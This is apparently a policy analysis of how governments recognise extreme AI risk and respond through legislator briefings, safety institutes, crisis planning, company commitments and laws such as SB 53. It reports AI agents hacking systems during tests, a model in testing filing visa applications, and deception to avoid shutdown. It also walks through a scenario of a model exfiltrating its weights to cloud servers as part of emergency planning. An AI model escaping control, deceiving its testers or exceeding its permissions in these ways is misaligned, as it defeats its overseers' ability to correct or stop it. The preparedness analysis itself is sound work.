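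*What Washington Says About AGI* found about 20 members who take AGI seriously, half as many as the previous count. Its author had one AI model search for every member's public statements and a second model score them, and warned that the results were subjective and noisy. Two of the Republicans on the list, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, were worried only about losing an AI race to China. A member can be convinced that AGI is coming and conclude that the United States should build it faster, so a rising count of members who discuss AGI is weak evidence of rising concern about extreme risk.

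Some members of Congress have spoken explicitly about the risk. At a hearing quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda told a witness that his testimony made clear that superintelligence is "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". She also asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. That possibility is a reason to talk to them as well as race them. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for a ban.

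Segerie's most quoted figure comes from the written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. His team searched all 1,534 for particular words. "Cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one, while 32 discussed biological risk. A reader objected that many organisations had described the danger in other words. Using an AI model to check every submission, the reader found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something close to it. The African Union, for instance, had warned that an AI system might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down. Segerie agreed that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow. He then used an AI model to reread the 64 submissions that his own tool had labelled as being about AI pursuing its own goals, and found that about nine, or 0.6% of all submissions, mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable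 superintelligence.

The two figures are consistent because they measure different things. About one submission in 14 mentioned a loss of control, and fewer than one in 100 went on to mention human extinction. Neither figure counts the organisations that worry about extinction but chose not to mention it. Segerie saw this happen when around ten groups, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The draft named no risks because the groups feared officials would stop reading if it did. CeSIA declined to sign it and sent its own.

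None of these counts shows that belief leads to action. To argue that it does, Segerie relies partly on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% with today's level of effort to about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement. He has since raised the 7% figure to about 19%. These are one careful person's guesses about what an agreement would achieve, not whether convincing legislators would produce one. Segerie also discloses that his think tank does the kind of work he wants funders to support.

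### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has tried to convince legislators one at a time. Its staff write to them, usually with no prior contact, explain the risk of extinction in a meeting and ask them to sign a public statement. By March 2026 they had briefed 279 lawmakers (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). By August they had briefed more than 400 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, according to the group's website (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*). More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers had signed the statement.

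The British campaign is the best documented. lgonza's assessment of it is favourable, but lgonza belongs to a volunteer network that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft, so the verdict should be discounted somewhat. The numbers are still informative. By 5 May 2026, about three full-time advisers had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed after a meeting.

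That rate is startling if signing means changing one's mind. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best persuasion methods tested, moved attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations, and he expects a single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser to achieve almost nothing. Much of the difference is probably because politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are already curious, and because adding a name to a list takes less conviction than fighting for a law.

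The wording makes signing easier too. The British statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction, which a signatory can accept as a fact about other people. In their own voice, signatories say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A signature therefore shows that a politician will publicly link AI to a grave danger and support some regulation, but not that he or she thinks extinction likely or would give up anything else to prevent it. Canadian signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* went further, asking their country to negotiate an international regime that would prohibit superintelligence and include checks on compliance.

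Most signatories also lack the power to act. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to late 2025, and about one with ControlAI, which had concentrated on ordinary MPs and peers. Ordinary MPs and peers can still press the government. In September 2026 more than 70 of them, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, was due to lead the Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, according to Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026).

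Burnham gave his warning eleven days later. ControlAI may have made it easier for him, since a prime minister takes less of a risk when scores of politicians from several parties have already said something similar. But the summer's break-ins and the AI Security Institute's letter had given him other reasons, and nobody can say how much the signatures added. lgonza's best comparison is Friends of the Earth's campaign for a British climate law, which began in 2005. The campaign won the support of 412 MPs and a binding act within three and a half years, but it had about 200,000 people writing letters and a public that already accepted the problem.

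### Measures that pass for other reasons

Legislators can make AI safer without mentioning extinction. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both American parties were floating AI proposals in September 2026 after a run of cyber incidents. A law that made developers test their models for hacking skills, guard them against theft and report break-ins would also help against loss of control. Even people who think the larger fear is nonsense could support it. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he considers the mayhem worrying and entirely avoidable.

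This objection defeats the strong claim that nothing serious can happen without recognition. It leaves a narrower point, that legislators write a law to fit the danger they have in mind. A cyber security law need not require anyone to check whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored, and it would hardly authorise a minister to halt the training of a model that has attacked no one. Segerie gives a comparable case from diplomacy. At the latest meeting of the G7 group of rich democracies, the main AI risk on the agenda was child safety. The ministers' declaration covered cyber-attacks and weapons of mass destruction but left out loss of control.

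Recognition matters most for measures that are expensive and have no benefit other than reducing extreme risk. A minister can justify a requirement to report break-ins by citing the ones that happened last summer, but needs a much stronger reason to stop a company from finishing a model that cost billions, and so far only an extreme risk would provide one.

### The charge of distraction

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* responded to the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk by warning that focusing on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. The Carnegie Endowment published a similar complaint that year. The objection returned in September 2026, after Coxon's post. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) wrote that presenting AI as a choice between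 apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and "AI war machines" while technology executives get very rich.

Advocates of recognition start from the premise that official attention is scarce, so they cannot simply reply that governments can worry about two things at once. If attention is scarce, a cabinet committee on losing control of AI may well leave ministers less time for one on surveillance.

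Their better reply is that extreme risks have not, so far, pushed other harms off the official agenda. In the UN submissions, cyber came up more than 30 times as often as superintelligence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how warnings of extreme risk affect the public in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about extinction made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. These findings may not apply to ministers, who, unlike survey respondents, have to divide a budget.

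The two camps' concerns also overlap more than their tone suggests. One commenter on Segerie's essay proposed answering complaints about racist AI by agreeing with them and adding that the companies could not make their systems stop even if they wanted to. Racist AI and extreme risks both come partly from developers' inability to control what their models do, and outside testing would help with both. The argument works less well for complaints about data centres and autonomous weapons, because these result from deliberate choices by people in charge, which making AI systems perfectly obedient would not change.

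### Whether the evidence is good enough

Other critics say that governments should not endorse a danger nobody has demonstrated. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the case for existential risk a speculative hypothesis, amplified by a financial bubble. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon rejected the warnings from Anthropic's researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for marketing. But Hubinger also said in the post that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That claim is much easier to check than his odds of extinction, since the company could refute it by publishing a plan.

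The summer's break-ins and the AI Security Institute's letter make the early steps of the argument firmer than they were in 2025. They don't establish the last step, from a system that does more than it is allowed to, to one that kills everyone. Narayan's doubts in September were about the steps in between.

A government can recognise the risk without proof, and can add that the risk is small, as Sunak did in 2023. States routinely prepare for events they think unlikely. Segerie adds that AI companies hold much of the missing evidence and have little reason to volunteer data that might justify restricting them. Regulators could demand it, but only after legislators had decided that the question was serious enough to give them that power. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence before recognising the risk may therefore never be able to collect it.

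This reply justifies some statements better than others. The present evidence easily supports a government saying that it doesn't know how dangerous these systems will become and intends to find out. It does not support the unqualified "would compromise" in ControlAI's British statement, because the state's own testers are so unsure how AI will develop. If an official endorses a scenario with a date attached and the date passes without incident, the next official who raises the subject will find it harder to be heard.

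## How recognition builds expertise and emergency preparation inside government

Once a government recognises an extreme AI risk, an easy next step is to hire people to find out how large it is. This costs little and upsets no company, and ministers who doubt the warnings can support it as readily as those who believe them. The firmest commitment in the Bletchley Declaration was to this kind of research.

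Britain began hiring before the Declaration. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, seven months before the summit, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* warned that advanced AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands or help people threaten international security. By May 2024 the institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The Declaration gave the institute a justification that 28 countries had signed, but it did not create this expertise. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, two of the institute's leaders, started from the summit's warning of catastrophic harm.

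The American institute depended more directly on an official statement. It opened in the federal standards agency within days of Biden's executive order of October 2023. The institute survived Trump's revocation of the order, but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. The new names reflect changed priorities, but a later leader who does not share the founders' worry may still want people who can test a model.

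At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members, whose resources differ greatly, have practised testing AI agents together for leaks of sensitive information and weaknesses in cyber security.

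| Government | Start of institute | Announced resources |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million in 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 10 to 20 billion won a year; at least 30 staff |
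| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

Canada and Australia each plan to spend less than a tenth of Britain's basic budget. The British science department, DSIT, had planned to cut the institute's funding from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the next four years. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an extra £120 million, which raises the four-year total by half. The pledge followed break-ins by AI agents that summer and official warnings that autumn, so it is hard to say how much of the money was due to the warnings.

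### A shared scientific report

Thirty countries at the Bletchley summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, so that governments would have a common account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio led the report, and an interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025. The second came out in February 2026, without the support of the United States.

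On 29 January 2025 the British technology secretary, Kyle (2025), sent the report's first edition to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. His accompanying letter opened with the government's plans for faster growth through AI. Committee members could then question ministers about the evidence without collecting it themselves. The countries had asked for the report to inform discussion at the next summit, and had not agreed to take any particular action if its findings were bad.

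A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can handle doubles every five months, as Narayan told Parliament, it grows about fivefold between editions. An update came out in October 2025, partly to keep up with such changes. National institutes can test models before release, so they have a better chance of giving ministers current information.

### From the laboratory to the minister

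Narayan's figure on hacking comes from tests by the AI Security Institute. AI companies let the institute's staff use their models, in some cases before release. The staff give each model security tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and find the longest ones it completes reliably. By comparing successive models, they can estimate how fast this maximum length is increasing.

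The AI Security Institute says it reports the results to developers, so that they can fix weaknesses before release, and tells policymakers in Britain and allied countries about new capabilities. Narayan reported the trend to Parliament in a written statement on 7 September 2026. Later that month the institute gained another route to ministers when Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister.

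No British law specifies what happens next. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but can't make it do so. No minister has to act when the tasks reach a certain length, either. Parliament could change this with a trigger, which would attach a legal duty to the result of the institute's existing test. For example, once a model can carry out a week-long attack on a hospital network unaided, its developer could be required to delay release until an outside expert has checked the safeguards.

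The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the same network, can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model and ask for changes, and the EU can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. An official would still have to decide that the result of an evaluation was bad enough to act on.

Britain's testers also have no legal right to see a model. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from them until American agencies had finished their own reviews (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The testers regained access after 17 days.

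### The case for learning first

Supporters of the British approach have good reasons to keep model testing separate from enforcement. A developer may be more willing to show an unfinished model to a scientist than to an inspector who can fine the company. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that regulatory powers would threaten the AI Security Institute's status as a trusted technical body. Cooperation has also produced results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting leading technical staff despite paying less than the companies.

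A law written before officials understand the technology may also regulate the wrong thing. Bengio's first report described an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose useless measures, while one that waits for clear proof may find society unprepared. Building expertise eases this dilemma because officials who already understand the models can draft a rule faster. In Computer Weekly, Narayan similarly praised the institute for giving the government its own scientists, who can study AI systems while they are still changing.

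These arguments justify separating testers from regulators, but not going without a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute itself proposed a narrow law on frontier AI alongside an independent testing body. A medicines agency can order a company to withdraw a drug based on research by scientists who have no such power, and AI regulation could work the same way.

Members of Parliament have pressed the government on AI regulation since the summer. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and what rules existed for reporting such incidents (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, another committee chair, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential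 interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any.

Byrne's committee gave a more definite answer in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal access to models, of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to halt deployment. The committee praised the AI Security Institute and wanted its work protected. It also noted that firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the strongest models. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it has much less control over what a company does with an unreleased model in California.

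### What a risk register does

Governments also need to prepare for warnings that come true. Many start with a risk register, which ranks possible emergencies by their likelihood and the damage they would do. The most detailed public discussion of AI's place in these registers is in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), written in a summer research programme at Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. The paper lists register updates among the preparations that governments are making, but it examines only Britain's register.

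Britain lists AI as a chronic risk, which officials define as a lasting pressure, such as antimicrobial resistance, that makes other dangers worse. An acute risk is one that would arrive as a distinct emergency. The classification affects how much planning follows. For an acute risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, a department takes the lead, and emergency services can plan for a specific kind of emergency. Listing AI as a chronic risk establishes that it matters but doesn't give emergency services a specific emergency to plan for.

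The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires British councils, police forces and ambulance services to assess the risk of emergencies and keep plans for them, and the register helps them choose which emergencies to plan for. Neither kind of entry in the register imposes a duty on anyone, including AI companies, or gives a minister the power to switch anything off.

Officials could find it hard to reclassify AI as an acute risk, even if they wanted to. The classified assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Including AI therefore requires an estimated date and probability, but experts disagree about AI timelines by orders of magnitude. Precise plans can also fail when a different event occurs, as happened when Britain prepared for influenza and then faced COVID-19.

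### Reports, plans and exercises

Legislators have started to require companies to report serious AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list duties in force in the EU and California, and another that begins in New York in January 2027. Each law is based on the assumption that the official who receives a report can work out what caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage. An official with no technical staff and no authority over the computers involved can only record the problem.

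Several groups have drafted response plans. RAND, an American research institute, outlined one for loss of control in 2025, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote about AI security incidents. Mengesha and colleagues object that each group examined one kind of danger in depth and left out the rest. They also cite a Chatham House study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three, the people who had to respond together built their working relationships during the crisis.

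In 2026 the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, assessed all 23 of the country's response capabilities and, for the first time, had a "red team" look for weaknesses in the assessment. Mengesha and colleagues regard this National Capabilities Assessment as Britain's only existing way to prepare for a sudden AI emergency, because the national risk register treats AI as a chronic problem.

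Ministers have spent most readily on biology. Britain's October package of about £600 million included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The biological spending is sensible because a vaccine works whether a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature caused the outbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models, so the laboratory will depend partly on companies whose products add to the danger. The biological measures would not help officials stop an AI system that had escaped its developer.

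### Planning around capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments imagine many different AI emergencies and ask what the state would need to be able to do in each, instead of trying to rank the dangers by likelihood. An ability that would be useful in many of these emergencies is worth having even if nobody knows which one will happen. Defence planners have worked this way for decades.

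The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber-attacks. Within each class, the researchers vary three yes-or-no features, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether few or many people have access to the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has improved itself. When several scenarios fit one combination, the researchers pick the most severe. Four full classes would contain 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the library's size as both 28 and 29.

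This procedure is supposed to stop planners from filling the library with whatever worries them most. American officials once drew up 15 scenarios for national emergencies, and 12 involved terrorism. The list of capabilities they derived from those scenarios also emphasized terrorism.

Next, the researchers define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power". They identify 65 capabilities and ask five questions about each one in each scenario.

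- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?
- Effectiveness (E): how much would it change the outcome, from 1 to 3?
- Externalities (X): how much harm would using it cause, from 1 to 3?

A government then chooses a rule for interpreting the answers. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability scores a point for every scenario in which A is true (it is needed), E is at least 2 (it helps at least somewhat) and X is at most 2 (it does no severe damage). A government that cares only about the worst cases would count only scenarios that threaten human existence and, within those, only capabilities that are necessary and at least partly effective.

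In the trial, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked above the other capabilities under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could begin with coordination before deciding how likely the dangers are or how cautious to be. They recommend two inexpensive steps, naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

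Four of the five rules count a capability that helps only somewhat, and coordination helps somewhat in almost any emergency, so the agreement between the rules is less impressive than it looks. Under the one rule that counts only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualifies in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system where it is deployed qualifies in 32%, more than any other capability. Governments should still coordinate, since containment is hardly possible without it. But a government that prepares only for coordination, which is cheaper, will lack the capability most likely to end the crisis.

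The trial also suggests which emergencies need the most preparation. The researchers put the gap between what a scenario demands and what a competent government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyber-attacks. States already have public health agencies and cyber defence centres. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated were all indispensable, so a government missing just one of those 12 might still fail.

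Those figures are provisional. A full assessment would need 65 × 28 = 1,820 separate judgements of a capability in a scenario, each covering all five questions and preferably made by several experts. The team did its own ratings, covering 13 capabilities and rating each at most twice. Where no state has tried something, such as shutting down an escaped AI, a rating of its effectiveness is an informed guess. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so each country would need a separate audit of the capabilities it actually has. Finally, the method doesn't include triggers, so a minister could use it to see that Britain needs a way to cut off computing power, but not to decide when to start funding it or when to use it.

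### An escaped model, step by step

One of the paper's examples is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. The researchers ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. This could happen, for example, to an AI company with offices in London in the early hours of a Saturday.

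An engineer on the night shift sees that the model has opened an account with a cloud provider and has been uploading large files to it for forty minutes. The files look like the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The government has no monitor inside the company, so it depends on this engineer for the first warning. Britain doesn't require companies to report AI incidents, so the company's lawyers may spend the morning deciding whether to tell anyone.

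They call the AI Security Institute at noon. Its staff must find out whether the model has escaped or a researcher has left a test running. They need the company's logs, the cloud provider's records and help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends Britain against cyber-attacks. The cloud provider may refuse to open a customer's account without a court order. This might take an hour if officials had already agreed on a procedure with the large providers, but otherwise it could take all weekend.

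Somebody also has to be in charge of the response. The AI minister, the cyber security centre and the prime minister's new cabinet committee could each claim that role. Mengesha and colleagues found that no body is responsible for this kind of planning across departments. In an emergency, officials may each assume that someone else is about to give the order.

Cutting off the rented machines is the decisive step. The provider might do it voluntarily, and probably would if the account used a stolen credit card. If it refuses, ministers could try the Civil Contingencies Act's emergency powers, which no government has used. They would have to show that an emergency threatened serious damage and that existing law was not enough. If a model had copied itself but harmed nobody, they might not be able to meet that test until it was too late for the powers to help. Alex Sobel's proposed amendment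 to the cyber security bill was meant to provide a more direct power to shut down data centres.

Shutting down a whole data centre to stop a dangerous model could harm people the model did not threaten, because hospitals and banks rent computers from the same companies. Officials therefore need someone who can identify the machines running the model. Acting early makes this easier because there are fewer copies to find, but it also means giving the order on weaker evidence.

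By Sunday the model may have rented machines in three other countries. A British minister cannot order a data centre in Texas or Singapore to close, so the government needs a named official in each country who will answer the phone, believe the evidence and have the power to act. The network of institutes is a good place to look for people who would understand the evidence, but most of them are testers who would have to persuade someone else to give the order.

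## From acknowledgement to rules for AI companies

The AI Security Institute can warn a minister about a model, but it cannot make the developer change anything. To get companies to act, governments have used voluntary commitments, statutes, and executive powers that presidents and ministries already hold. These differ in whom they bind, what they require, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks the terms.

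### The White House pledges of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight commitments, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyber-attacks. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their models' weights from theft, and help outsiders report weaknesses. The remaining commitments were to label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that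 September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies did not say what they would do if a test went badly. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the pledges did not connect test results to the decision to release a model. The companies also did not explain how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights, which would let anyone download and alter the model.

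The scope was also odd, because the July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that stayed just behind the leader had therefore promised nothing about its next model. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The White House appointed nobody to check whether companies kept their word and set no penalty if they didn't. A company that broke its word risked bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, for deceiving the public.

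### How far companies kept them

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out what the 16 companies had done. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledges. One is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

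The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. On securing model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements that let the American AI safety institute test their models. They were also the only two to have tested for every type of risk named in the pledges.

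A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but not describe its defences, because the details would help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

Other scores are too generous. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92.2%, largely because companies that make no audio or video models automatically received full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with a child safety charity, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

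The 54% is therefore best understood as the share of the promises that an outsider could confirm. It can't measure how much the pledges changed the companies' behavior, because nobody recorded what the companies were doing beforehand, and some would have tested their models anyway. But the White House announced the pledges partly to earn the public's trust, and 54% is poor by that standard, since people have little reason to trust a promise they can't check.

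### The Seoul pledges of 2024

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which reached further beyond the United States than any earlier set of company pledges. Wang and colleagues' list of signatories includes most of the large American companies, as well as Zhipu of China, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and two developers from the United Arab Emirates.

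The Seoul pledges addressed the omission that Ee and O'Brien had found. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. As written, this is the strongest promise AI companies have made to governments, because it specifies a condition and what the company will do if that condition is met.

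However, each company set its own thresholds, and each decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. A company could keep the promise by setting a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025. By the end of that year, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Four companies had joined the original 16 signatories by then, so about two in five of the 20 had missed the part of the pledge that was easiest to verify, and they suffered no penalty.

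### The accord of 29 September 2026

The next large round of promises followed the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023 and in Seoul, were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

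1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber-attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
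4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. But the law requires these checks, accounting standards define correct accounts, and an auditor who approves false ones can lose the right to practise. The accord has no equivalent legal duty, standards or penalty. The companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) noted. This matters because Anthropic had recently redacted a lot of evidence from an evaluator's report.

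Trump called the accord "morally binding" and thought the companies should police themselves. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act against a company that breaks a public promise.

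Still, the accord usefully goes further than the 2023 pledges, in which the companies promised to test their products. In 2026 they promised that outsiders would test the companies' safety controls, during training as well as after release. The earlier checks matter because the summer's incidents happened during testing, before any product reached a customer. The slow progress is less encouraging, since five of the six signatories had already promised in 2023 to let independent experts test their systems, and three years later they were still agreeing to hire an outside evaluator.

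### A task force and some dates

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that on 4 October Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of three vice chairs.

According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model that was undergoing tests had submitted visa applications. The task force, which had not yet formally met, then told AI companies to report and immediately correct any such behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or companies that refused to take the blame (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts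 work with a 120-day clock*), but they did not say what they would do to a company that reported late.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber security, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The last topic at least puts loss of control on an official American agenda. A vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. Members did not discuss new laws or rules.

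On 3 December the task force and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

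The deadlines are an improvement because journalists can check on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. They will find it harder to tell whether the auditor is doing useful work, since nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. An auditor hired in December may also have to ask the company what to audit because, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), the companies and the task force have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor.

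### How a danger becomes a legal definition

A law that imposes duties must define words like "catastrophic", which diplomats left vague at Bletchley. Companies need to know which models the law covers, and courts need to know what counts as a breach. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that settles these points for frontier AI.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties under SB 53.

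SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyber-attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Fifty casualties are far fewer than the millions in Chin's definition of a catastrophe. A low number makes sense in a statute, because a developer that takes precautions against an attack that could kill 50 people will also be better prepared for one that could kill a million.

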